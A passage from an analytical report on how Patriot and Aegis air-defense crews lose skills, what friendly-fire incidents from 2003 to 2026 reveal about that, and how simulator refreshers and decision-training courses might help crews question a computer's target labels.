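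If aptitude strongly affects performance, a change in recruiting can look like a change in skill. This year's operators might score lower than those of five years ago because they practiced less or had a worse course, or because the Army recruited people with lower aptitude. A fair comparison would match operators on aptitude or, better, follow the same people over time.

The finding also means the Army could improve its crews by assigning higher-scoring recruits to Patriot. These recruits would need less training and experience to reach a given standard, though other branches would want them too. However, even capable recruits would still have to learn to question the computer's label.

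The comparison with experience may mean that aptitude matters a great deal, or that operators learned rather little in a year at the console. The second reading would fit Hawley's argument, because people who repeat drills for a year without expert feedback shouldn't be expected to improve much. The comparison alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. The benefit of frequent training is ambiguous too, since operators may have learned something new from the practice or merely been kept from forgetting.

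These results come from enlisted operators of a much earlier version of Patriot, but an officer usually decides whether to fire. Destroying hostile aircraft is also a different skill from recognizing a friendly one, so the results are better evidence of general competence than of whether an operator would catch the computer's mistakes.

### The new 14W specialty

A staffing change that the Army planned for October 2026 could affect both how much soldiers learn and how much they retain. It concerns the fire control (14E) and launcher (14T) specialties. The U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) announced a new specialty alongside them, the Air and Missile Defense Systems Repairer.

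An Army spokesman cited in Terrill (2026), *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*, described the change as a merger of 14E and 14T. But Colonel Angela Chipman, of the Army's personnel staff, told Task & Purpose that both specialties would stay "for the foreseeable future" and become slightly smaller. The new specialty would have about 300 soldiers, some of them recruits and some volunteers from the existing specialties. Chipman's account is more specific and fits the small number of soldiers involved, so "merger" seems to overstate what is happening for now.

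The Army argues that the new specialty offers flexibility. Chipman compared its soldiers to a "Swiss Army knife", useful across air-defense equipment, but acknowledged that deep knowledge of one system is sometimes valuable too. Repair work could also improve soldiers' understanding of the system, and Patriot soldiers ranked incomplete understanding as the most harmful problem.

An article in Small Wars Journal argues against merging Patriot fire-control and launcher jobs, assuming a full merger. Fire control is mostly computer work and launchers are mostly mechanical, so skill at one may not help much with the other. Crews in the Middle East may also have no time to cross-train without weakening the defenses they operate, and burnout is already a serious concern. The article contrasts this with the Army's merger of its drone operators and drone repairers, which makes sense because one soldier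 can both fly and fix most of today's small drones. Patriot batteries have not become simpler in the same way.

The laboratory's findings give the critics some support. In 2006, maintenance already took up more than half of the American enlisted course, while Israeli Patriot operators trained only for the air battle. A broader job could leave even less time for learning to identify aircraft. It could also put launcher soldiers who never learned to fight an air battle at consoles, and fire control operators who spend a year on repairs may forget how to fight one.

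The new specialty has only about 300 soldiers, so ordinary turnover and growth will probably affect more crews than it will. TWZ reported that the Army planned to enlarge its Patriot force by a quarter, and quoted General James Mingus as saying that one battalion had been deployed in and around the Middle East for close to 500 days. A battalion can gain a lot of experience in that time and lose much of it when its veterans leave or move to new units.

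## What friendly-fire incidents and recent combat show

Combat tests crews on the skills that are hardest to practice in peacetime. If those skills fade badly, crews that have gone years without firing should do poorly when attacked. Since 2003, US crews have shot down three friendly aircraft, but many other crews have fought well the first time they came under attack.

### The British Tornado, March 2003

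Late on March 22, 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended toward its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it with the identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defense.

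The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry board listed eight contributory factors, several of which had little to do with the crew's skill. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, covering types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw less of the airspace than they should have. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

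The US investigation put more weight on the Tornado's IFF system. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board described the crew as "fully trained", but said their training covered generic threats rather than the specific threat from Iraq or how to spot false alarms. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

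Skill decay explains this incident poorly. The lieutenant who decided to fire had just finished training, so he or she had had little time to forget it, and the training had not focused on the skill the situation required. Refresher training in the same drills might even have made the crew quicker to fire.

### The Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Batteries therefore kept their launchers on standby, which prevented a launch even though the system stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, this workaround contributed to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Hawley describes what happened:

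1. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's control center told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director only meant them to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired without any further order.
4. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been. It found White's jet there instead.

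Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or, under pressure, didn't remember what readying a launcher would do. Skill decay doesn't explain the second possibility well, because the standby workaround was less than two weeks old and nobody could have mastered it and then lost it through years of disuse. The rule that automatic mode fires unless someone stops it was much older, and a director could have been rusty on that. But forgetting during an attack which mode is on is more like losing awareness of the situation.

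An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it concluded there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

That seems to conflict with the official findings. Investigators determined that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary did not specify which procedures. Both accounts could be true if training or commanders had taught soldiers habits that differed from the written rules. Hawley's view carries weight because his team studied both incidents, but he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, and the shootdowns vindicated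 him.

If Hawley is right, his account counts against skill decay, because these crews apparently applied their training, and crews whose skills had decayed would have been unable to. Some operators may once have known how to question the computer and lost the skill. However, the Army added instruction in querying the system's labels after 2003, which suggests that most crews had never learned much about it.

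The Army's technical fix also points to a design problem. Hawley's earlier article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does the same job as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Under this setting, the director's order alone could not have fired a missile, regardless of the director's memory.

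### Nine successes in the same war

American Patriot crews also shot down all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged in 2003, according to an Army count reported for a Texas television station (Riggs 2004, *Blue On Blue*). Patriot's first war had been twelve years earlier, so most of these soldiers had probably never fired at an enemy. If their skills had largely collapsed, one might expect some misses.

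But Patriot's automation does the most against ballistic missiles. The crew has to set up the system properly, keep it working and let it fire. The nine successes are good evidence that crews could do this, and it would be unfair to judge them only by the two shootdowns. The successes are much weaker evidence that crews could overrule the computer when it was wrong, since it was right all nine times.

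### First fights in the Red Sea

The Navy's recent record is more encouraging. On October 19, 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group, had launched from Yemen. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then the Navy's top officer, later credited the ship with 51 engagements in six months. The Houthis had not hit any US warships by late December 2024, though a chart in a Navy investigation, described by Air Force Times, showed more than 200 attempted attacks on Navy forces by then.

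Crews without combat experience can therefore defend a ship well, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument that human control is nominal. Missile attacks on ships also demand more of a crew than a quiet watch does, because drones, cruise missiles and friendly aircraft can all be in the air at once. But these successes are not a very severe test of skill decay. Carney's crew had no combat experience, but it was in practice, having left Florida only about three weeks before its first fight, after months of preparation. A better test would be a crew that had to fight after a year or two with little training, but the Navy tries not to deploy ships in that condition.

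In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea misidentified an American MQ-9 Reaper drone and fired at it. The missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg coordinated air defense for the warships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On December 22, 2024, it fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

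A 152-page Navy investigation released in December 2025 describes an evening in which one source of information after another failed. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, went down for about three hours after the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the strike group reassigned more jets to air defense, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) recounts that as the jets came home, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center was changing over, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

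The cruiser's IFF was also malfunctioning, and the sailors on watch didn't know it. Observers on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", the watch took them for cruise missiles, and the ship fired twice within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

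The cruiser Gettysburg had been fending off Houthi missiles and drones shortly beforehand, so its crew's retention interval for shooting at missiles was hours at most. The crew had much less practice working with the carrier and its aircraft. The two ships had spent nearly 60 percent of their time under way apart, and Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

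The investigators' findings support several explanations:

| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A group exercise of two days instead of ten | Skill never learned |
| Seven of the last 45 days with the group | Decay, or skill never learned |
| IFF failure that the watch did not know about | Faulty equipment and poor reporting |
| No part in planning the night's strikes | Poor organization |
| Too much reliance on information from the ship's systems | Overtrust |
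| A captain with "low situational awareness" | Lost awareness |

Decay is more plausible here than in either Patriot case, because six weeks of mostly separate operations could have weakened whatever teamwork the group had built. The effect was probably modest. At the average rate in Tatel's analysis, accuracy falls by about 0.37 SD over six weeks without practice, including the quick early loss. That rate comes from motor tasks, so it only roughly applies to coordination between ships. The short exercise and the official's complaint suggest that the group never developed much teamwork.

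One finding comes closer to describing a lost skill. Investigators concluded that sailors and officers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", meaning that they didn't speak up firmly when a colleague or superior was making a mistake. They had trained and been certified in this, according to the passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The failure would be skill decay if they could do this when they were certified but no longer could in December.

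However, the certificate may have covered a much easier situation than contradicting a captain in the middle of the night, during an attack, with failing equipment. People can also stay silent on one occasion without having lost the ability to speak up. Investigators thought physical and psychological factors might have impaired the watch's understanding of events, and fatigue may have played a part. They also called watchstanders' proficiency "deficient", and Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that they were not adequately trained or proficient. Both descriptions could fit a skill that had faded or one that had never been good enough.

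U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) named three causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It did not mention the equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown, as TWZ reported. A working IFF would probably have prevented the mistake, but the crew's skill still mattered, because a crew needs its own judgment most when the equipment that normally identifies aircraft has failed.

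Some of the crew's skills may also have been outdated. Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), so sailors who had learned on older ships might have had habits that no longer suited the software. Checking this would require knowing which version each member of the watch had trained on, and for how long.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

Patriot crews had a large success on June 23, 2025, when they defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base alongside Qatari Patriot crews. The oldest American was a 28-year-old captain, and the youngest was a 21-year-old private with less than two years in the military. Caine believed the defense was the largest single Patriot engagement in US history.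 President Trump said the defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles and let the other go because it posed no threat, but the Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base.

The very young soldiers performed impressively, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that inexperienced crews will fail. But a private who had joined less than two years earlier had recently finished training, so their performance doesn't show how crews do after many years without practice.

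The crews also knew several hours ahead that an attack was likely, which gave them time to recover any skill they had lost, as the players of the oil-rig game did. The targets were relatively clear, and the United States had already moved most of its aircraft and personnel out of the base, which reduced the risk of hitting a friendly jet. If the crews used automatic mode, the computer handled much of the engagement. Al Udeid is therefore strong evidence that the crews could prepare and run the system under pressure, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have caught a wrong label.

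### The 2026 war with Iran

In the war that began on February 28, 2026, the best-known case of friendly fire may not have involved an air-defense crew at all. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 2, and all six people aboard ejected safely. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean a missile battery on the ground. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.)

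Within days, journalists reported a different explanation. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). A second official said it happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that people familiar with the incident also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had probably fired the missiles. CENTCOM declined to confirm this while it was investigating.

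In June, Iranian state television interviewed three pilots who claimed to have caused the confusion by bombing Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait. They too said that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15Es, as Janes reported. This adds little, because they could have read it in the news. They also placed their raid on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down shortly after 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on the third day. A fighter is still the most likely explanation, and if it is correct, the incident provides no direct evidence about skills at a Patriot or Aegis console.

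An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

The Iranian pilots' account of their raid, even if true, doesn't show that air-defense crews had lost any skills. The pilots claimed to have flown below 50 feet. At that height, the curve of the Earth hides an aircraft from a truck-mounted radar until it is roughly 25 kilometers away, a distance a fast jet covers in under two minutes. Even a crew that made no mistakes might have had too little time to respond.

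Much less is public about how individual crews performed during the war, though many were operating almost constantly. Defeated attacks get less attention than lost fighters, and a crew's correct decision not to shoot at a friendly jet rarely gets any. A high interception rate would be a good sign for the defense as a whole, but it would reflect the radars, the missiles and the level of automation as well as the crews.

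### Why these cases cannot measure decay

Combat shows, at best, how well a crew performs a skill after a period without using it. Distinguishing lost skill from skill never learned also requires the crew's scores from the end of training. Public accounts of the shootdowns describe crews as "trained" or "certified" but omit each person's test score and when they last practiced the skill that failed.

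There are also too few engagements to show whether disuse raises the error rate. American Patriot crews made 11 engagements in the main phase of the 2003 war, and two of those, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Even if each engagement were an independent trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying error rate would run from about 2 to 52 percent. If regularly practiced crews wrongly engaged a friendly aircraft in 5 percent of their engagements, and a year of disuse doubled this to 10 percent, researchers would need about 435 engagements from each kind of crew to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Engagements in the same attack share a radar picture and often a crew, so the number needed would be higher.

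The mistakes are hard to count. Gettysburg targeted three Navy jets, fired at two and shot down one. The German ship's crew made a similar kind of error, but no aircraft was lost. Nobody publishes how often crews correctly hold their fire on doubtful tracks, so there is no way to calculate how often they judge such tracks correctly.

Comparing crews with and without recent combat would not solve the problem, because crews that fight often also face harder situations. They have more friendly aircraft in the air and more worn equipment, and they may be more tired. A crew on a quiet coast with no returning fighters has no chance to shoot one down by mistake. A simple comparison could therefore make combat experience look harmful even if it greatly improved a crew's skill.

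Secrecy makes these problems worse. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, the Navy redacted the Gettysburg report more heavily than the other three it released that day, and many of the report's conclusions are missing from the public version.

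Unlike researchers, investigators want to establish what went wrong, who was responsible and what commanders should change. They can do that without finding out whether a weak operator was once a strong one, so decay may have played a part even if they don't mention it. The cases do show that crews can fail without a long period of disuse, since a lieutenant fresh from training and a cruiser crew that had just been in combat both fired at friendly aircraft. Future investigations could be more informative about decay if they recorded each operator's scores at the end of training and when they last practiced the skill in question.

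## Refresher training on simulators

Refresher training is practice after initial training that restores or maintains a skill. Patriot and Aegis crews often do it on simulators because they can't schedule real missile attacks for practice. Trainers need an operator's past scores and the date of their last practice to decide when the operator should practice again, but investigators rarely record either.

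### How a refresher works

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) favor the explanation that skills decay because they become harder to retrieve from memory, though they remain stored there. An operator who has approved the computer's labels for a year may struggle to recall how to check one. A refresher makes the operator retrieve the neglected skill, which makes it easier to retrieve next time.

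Refreshers can be much shorter than the original course because people relearn quickly, as the oil-rig players did. But a refresher only helps the skills it exercises. An hour of shooting down ballistic missiles does little for an operator who has forgotten how to identify aircraft when the main radio link is down.

People usually remember a skill for longer if they spread their practice over several sessions. An hour after a session, the procedure is still fresh, so recalling it takes little effort and probably strengthens the memory less. In the naval warfare game, volunteers who trained over two weeks kept more of their skill at a familiar mission than those who trained over one week. That experiment spaced out initial training, but if the same holds for refreshers, a battery with four hours of simulator time every three months should split it into several short sessions.

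Sessions can also be too far apart. Tatel estimates that people lose all the accuracy they gained in training after about 15 months without regular use. His figures imply that about four fifths of the gain is gone after a year, so an annual refresher would come very late for the average operator unless the loss levels off before then.

### Evidence that occasional practice helps

In some of the studies Tatel collected, people had a few chances to practice during the gap, such as an earlier retest, access to a simulator or a work placement. These studies supplied 83 of the 829 accuracy results. Accuracy fell 0.06 SD a month more slowly in them than in the other studies, a large difference given an average loss of 0.08 SD a month. The difference was the same size for mixed scores but was not statistically significant, and there was no clear benefit for speed.

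Because this comparison is between different studies, the tasks or the people may explain part of the difference. An error in the other direction is also likely, because any unreported practice in the other studies would make practice look less useful than it is.

A review of research on complex cognitive skills, which are closer to the skill of identifying a track, also found that even minor refreshers have an effect (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). Marina Klostermann, one of the researchers, said that people with more ability, motivation and experience are more likely to retain a skill and apply it in new situations. Two operators who took the same course may therefore need refreshers at different times.

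### Hands-on practice, tests and mental rehearsal

Frank and Kluge compared three kinds of refresher in three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant while monitoring the level of one tank. In the first experiment, they had three minutes to carry out 13 steps in a fixed order. In the second, they also had to choose between two sets of further steps, depending on a temperature. In the third, they had to interrupt the main procedure with a short second one whenever another tank became too full or too empty.

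Everyone trained for two hours. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment returned for a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group repeated the start-up.
- The test group had to perform it as a test.
- The rehearsal group went through it without operating the plant, a method that can include picturing the steps, taking notes or making a drawing.

The fourth group had no refresher. After another week, all the students had to start the plant without help.

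Refreshers reduced mistakes on all three versions of the task, and hands-on practice reduced them most. A test did not work better than more practice, although classroom research had suggested it would because recalling something unaided takes more effort. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that testing people on carrying out a procedure helped more than testing only their knowledge of it.

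These experiments covered only two weeks. The refresher groups also spent half an hour longer on the task than the fourth group, so the results show that extra practice helps but don't show when it helps most. The version with a temperature check resembles what a crew does when it falls back on a second way of identifying aircraft after the first fails, but no student had to decide whether the plant's computer was wrong.

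Some evidence also comes from workplaces. In *What should I do now?*, a study in the chemical industry, 24 trainee technicians took a refresher in virtual reality. They made fewer errors in emergencies and responded faster. In a separate trial with 45 people, three short game-like sessions at work increased the teamwork behaviors they taught. Both trials were small, but the participants were refreshing skills they might need in their jobs.

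This evidence supports hands-on sessions for air-defense crews, with mental rehearsal as a supplement. A crew could rehearse on a quiet shift, without using a simulator or taking the battery off alert, by talking through what it would do if an aircraft failed to answer an identification signal.

### Choosing the date of the next session

A fixed calendar ensures that operators have done the required training recently (currency), but not that they can do the task well (proficiency). A model of forgetting can instead set a refresher date for each person. It predicts when the person's score will fall too low, then corrects the prediction using their actual score.

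Suppose two operators, Diaz and Evans, finish training with scores of 90 in a simulated air battle. The standard deviation is 10, and a competent operator scores 80. To leave a margin, the trainer wants to retrain each when their predicted score falls to 85. At Tatel's average rate for accuracy, they lose 2.5 points early on and then 0.8 points a month, so their scores should reach 85 after about three months.

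When they return, the trainer records their first attempt, since further practice could hide a loss. Diaz scores 85, as predicted, but Evans scores 81, which implies a loss of about 2.2 points a month after the early loss. One low score could be bad luck, so the trainer raises Evans's estimated rate only halfway toward that figure, to about 1.5 points a month. Both operators then practice until they score 90 again. At the new rate, Evans should drop to 85 in about seven weeks.

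| Session | Diaz: score before practice | Diaz: next session in | Evans: score before practice | Evans: next session in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 90 | 3 months | 90 | 3 months |
| First refresher | 85 | 3 months | 81 | 7 weeks |
| Second refresher | 87 | 5 months | 86 | 9 weeks |

In this example, both operators do better than predicted at the second refresher, so the trainer can leave longer gaps between refreshers. If they had done worse, the trainer would have shortened the gaps.

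A refresher schedule would need separate scores for identifying tracks, overriding the computer and firing, because a high total could hide a weakness in one of them. Each test would also need a new simulated air battle of about the same difficulty. Recent combat would postpone a crew member's next session only for the skills they used in that combat.

### The simulators crews use

Patriot crews can practice on the Reconfigurable Tabletop Trainer, a simulator with two 30-inch simulated touch screens. Weirauch's *Modernize the System* describes it largely through interviews with staff at Raytheon, which makes Patriot. The simulator imitates the radar display, controls and crew stations, and several crews can train on it at once. Earlier Patriot trainers needed very large classrooms, but this one is compact enough for deployed units as well as the Army's air-defense school.

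The tabletop trainer runs a subset of Patriot's operational software, which Raytheon says lets it receive updates without the usual delay. This should help operators whose skills suit an older version. But the trainer omits some of the real software, and crews can't use it to learn to recognize software faults it doesn't reproduce.

The Navy's Combined Integrated Air and Missile Defense and Anti-Submarine Warfare Trainer (CIAT) is a large shore-based simulator. Watch teams defend against aircraft and missiles while hunting submarines, so they have to divide their attention as they might at sea. According to ExecutiveGov, trainees can replay the decisions they made, which could help an instructor find out why someone missed a track. An operator who sees the problem at once in the replay may have lost awareness during the simulated battle, while one who still can't see it may lack the skill.

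The Navy opened an Aegis Virtual Operator Trainer at Yokosuka, Japan, in April 2022, with six operator stations and one for an instructor. Naval Education and Training Command describes it as running "real tactical code" and being cheap enough to put at major naval bases as well as in schools, so that captains can bring their own sailors. The Yokosuka version teaches Baseline 9, one generation of Aegis software, so it is less suitable for sailors whose ships run another. Six stations also can't hold a full watch of ten or twelve people, so the trainer can show whether two operators agree about a track but is less useful for testing whether a warning would get through a whole combat information center.

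The Navy credited the virtual trainer with "maximizing knowledge retention", but its announcement gave no scores to support this. More time on realistic software probably helps. To find out how much, the Navy would have to test sailors some months later and compare those who had used the trainer with similar sailors who had not.

### Realistic equipment and realistic decisions

Transfer is the degree to which people apply what they learn in training to the real task. It depends partly on how closely the simulator looks and works like the real equipment (physical realism) and partly on whether trainees have to make the same decisions as in the real task, with the same information and time.

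A simulator that perfectly copies a Patriot van trains judgment poorly if every track on its screens is correctly labeled. An instructor with a map and a stopwatch can make an officer use more judgment by giving conflicting reports about an aircraft. But crews can't practice aborting a missile on a map, because that requires the right controls.

Refreshers should probably concentrate on decisions, since the Boeing 747 pilots had more trouble navigating and diagnosing faults than handling the controls.

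Frank and Kluge (2017) distinguish retaining a skill over time from using it to solve a new problem, which they call adaptive transfer. A refresher can support one without supporting the other. The students in the three waste-water experiments returned to a procedure they had already learned, so their results are evidence about retention. A Patriot crew facing a friendly jet with a misleading label needs adaptive transfer as well.

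### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army has tried to train Patriot crews in decision-making without replicating their equipment. Graves and colleagues found that crews in training rarely faced a real decision beyond ranking their tasks. Such decisions came up only once or twice a day, in about half of the simulated battles. The researchers therefore built a laptop course, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, that fits many decisions into a few hours.

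Researchers asked 26 experts at the air-defense school which situations demand real judgment, and identified nine. One was a track with the wrong label, such as an aircraft or missile moving at an unusual speed for its type. Others included enemy and friendly aircraft whose tracks merge, an enemy flying in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, and a fault that appears during an attack.

The course's five modules are set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States so that they contain no secrets. For each problem, trainees see a series of still pictures of a radar screen and a page of information. They choose or rank possible actions and mark the facts that influenced them. In the early modules, they get feedback after each problem or a chance to reconsider a poor answer. Later, they must make several decisions in a row, and bad decisions lead to disaster in the story before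 trainees can try again.

A panel of four experienced Patriot soldiers agreed on a set of answers, and the software measures how far a trainee's rankings are from theirs. It subtracts the panel's rank for each action from the trainee's, squares the differences and adds them up. In the researchers' example, the worst possible total is 26. The software would label an answer with a total of 2 "similar" to the panel's, one with a total of 8 "related" and one with a total of 24 "dissimilar".

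The researchers tried the course on 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, before mid-2016, so the results don't cover crews from the recent fighting. Sixteen were enlisted fire control soldiers and four were warrant officers. Thirteen worked as tactical control assistants, and more than half had been in their current job for six months or less. No lieutenants took part, although they often serve as the officer who decides whether to fire.

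All 20 soldiers used the trainer in a single session and spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the modules. The researchers recorded the soldiers' module scores and asked for their opinions, but did not separately test their decision-making before or after the session. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary training.

| Module | Average score, as reported |
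|---|---|
| Beginner | 76% |
| Intermediate | 64% |
| Advanced 1 | 53% |
| Advanced 2 | 42% |
| Advanced 3 | 48% |

The last figure may be too high. The problems in that module add up to 19 points, but the percentage seems to assume a maximum of 15. Out of 19, the average would be 39 percent. In any case, the modules got harder and offered less help, so the soldiers could have learned something even though their scores fell.

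The evidence of improvement comes from a questionnaire after the session, on which soldiers rated their skills before and after the training in 11 areas, from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others). Average ratings rose in every area, and six of the rises were statistically significant. The average for setting work priorities, for example, rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The average for countering wrongly labeled tracks rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which narrowly missed significance, though some smaller rises were significant.

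These six results are weak evidence of learning. Soldiers may feel more capable right after a two-hour course without performing any better, and none of the results would remain statistically significant under the strictest common correction for running 11 tests. The soldiers did take the course seriously. Eighteen called the scenarios realistic and 15 found them challenging, but eight found them frustrating. Some disagreed with the panel's answers, partly because their batteries followed different procedures.

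Nobody retested the soldiers later. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the course improved decisions in real operations, and recommend a longer study with more soldiers from different units. They also conclude that trainers may not need a detailed copy of a secret system to teach judgment. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the laptop course with a more realistic simulator.

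The course also makes decisions easier than they would be in a real engagement. It collects the relevant facts on one page, whereas a Patriot operator has to search several displays for them. It also rewards good answers regardless of how long they take. A soldier could therefore score well in the course but, in a real engagement, fail to find the fact that shows a label is wrong before the missile launches.

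### Measures proposed in 2019

After their interviews with Patriot soldiers, Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven ways to improve training in supervisory control:

1. Measure the skills themselves with standard yardsticks, as well as the outcome of the battle.
2. Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, and what its limits are.
3. Help them understand early on how the crew, the system and higher headquarters fit together.
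4. Teach them to foresee the indirect effects of their actions, for instance by discussing scenarios as a team away from the equipment.
5. Teach crews good ways to share and check work before they start practicing air battles.
6. Teach them which data and messages they need to follow the battle, and where these come from.
7. Train operators in one another's roles before they deploy.

The researchers didn't test these measures, but most of them address the problem soldiers ranked as most harmful, which was not understanding the system. Several need little or no simulator time. Better ways to measure skill would also make refreshers easier to schedule, because the outcome of a battle is a poor guide to skill. A crew that accepts every label without checking will get a perfect result whenever the computer is right.

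### Can simulators prepare crews for extreme cases?

Hawley doubts that routine training prepares crews for the unusual or ambiguous tracks that the computer handles badly. Trainers can only write scenarios about problems they have thought of, so a crew may pass every simulator session and still be unprepared for a wrong engagement whose cause nobody foresaw.

One reply is that many dangerous cases are not very hard to foresee. Hawley himself mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews nearly shot down friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War because the aircraft were mislabeled or misidentified. Trainers could have built scenarios from those reports long before the two shootdowns of 2003. Trainers could also start teaching crews about a software fault the day after it is found, while designers may take years to fix it.

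Trainers can also prepare crews for unforeseen problems by varying the misleading tracks. In one scenario, a friendly jet might fail to answer an identification signal, and in another, two aircraft might merge into one track. Crews would get used to looking for evidence against a track's label, which helps even when the cause of the error is new.

The evidence for this kind of training is encouraging but limited. The naval game videos helped people with an unfamiliar mission, but practice with puzzling instruments did not seem to help the Boeing 747 pilots, perhaps because it covered too few kinds of failure. A refresher that repeats the 2003 shootdowns every six months could also cover too few.

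Misleading scenarios can also teach crews to doubt too much. If half the tracks labeled as missiles in a simulator turn out to be friendly jets, operators may hesitate when a real missile arrives. Graves and colleagues point out that a missile carrying a weapon of mass destruction could do far more harm than the loss of an aircrew. Trainers should therefore include many correctly labeled attackers, and score crews on the missiles they let through as well as on the friendly aircraft they shoot down.

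Varying the simulated battles takes a lot of work. The simulated aircraft and ships in military training are often "semi-automated", meaning software controls most of what they do. In 2015, Wray, Priest and colleagues explained that people typically still had to supervise them to make their behavior serve the training. AI that could write scenarios and control the simulated forces without this help would let a battery practice on new battles every week and make it harder for crews to memorize the right responses.

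Automated coaching would be harder to get right, because the experts who helped with the Patriot course rarely agreed on every aspect of a problem. A program that marked every departure from one expert's answer as a mistake could discourage the independent judgment it was meant to teach. A more useful program would show trainees which evidence they had overlooked and accept more than one sensible decision.

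Even a perfect simulator scenario leaves out the long wait before a real attack. Trainees arrive rested and know that something is about to happen, while a deployed crew may be many hours into a shift. Simulator refreshers can therefore restore the skill of questioning a track's label, but they do not show whether a tired operator would notice the track in the first place. An unannounced simulated track on the crew's own console, late in an ordinary shift, would test that better.

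## Embedded training on the operational equipment

Embedded training uses built-in software or attached devices to show simulated targets on the consoles a crew operates in combat. This lets a ship's watch team train at sea and a Patriot crew train in the van it would fight from.

### How simulated tracks reach a real console

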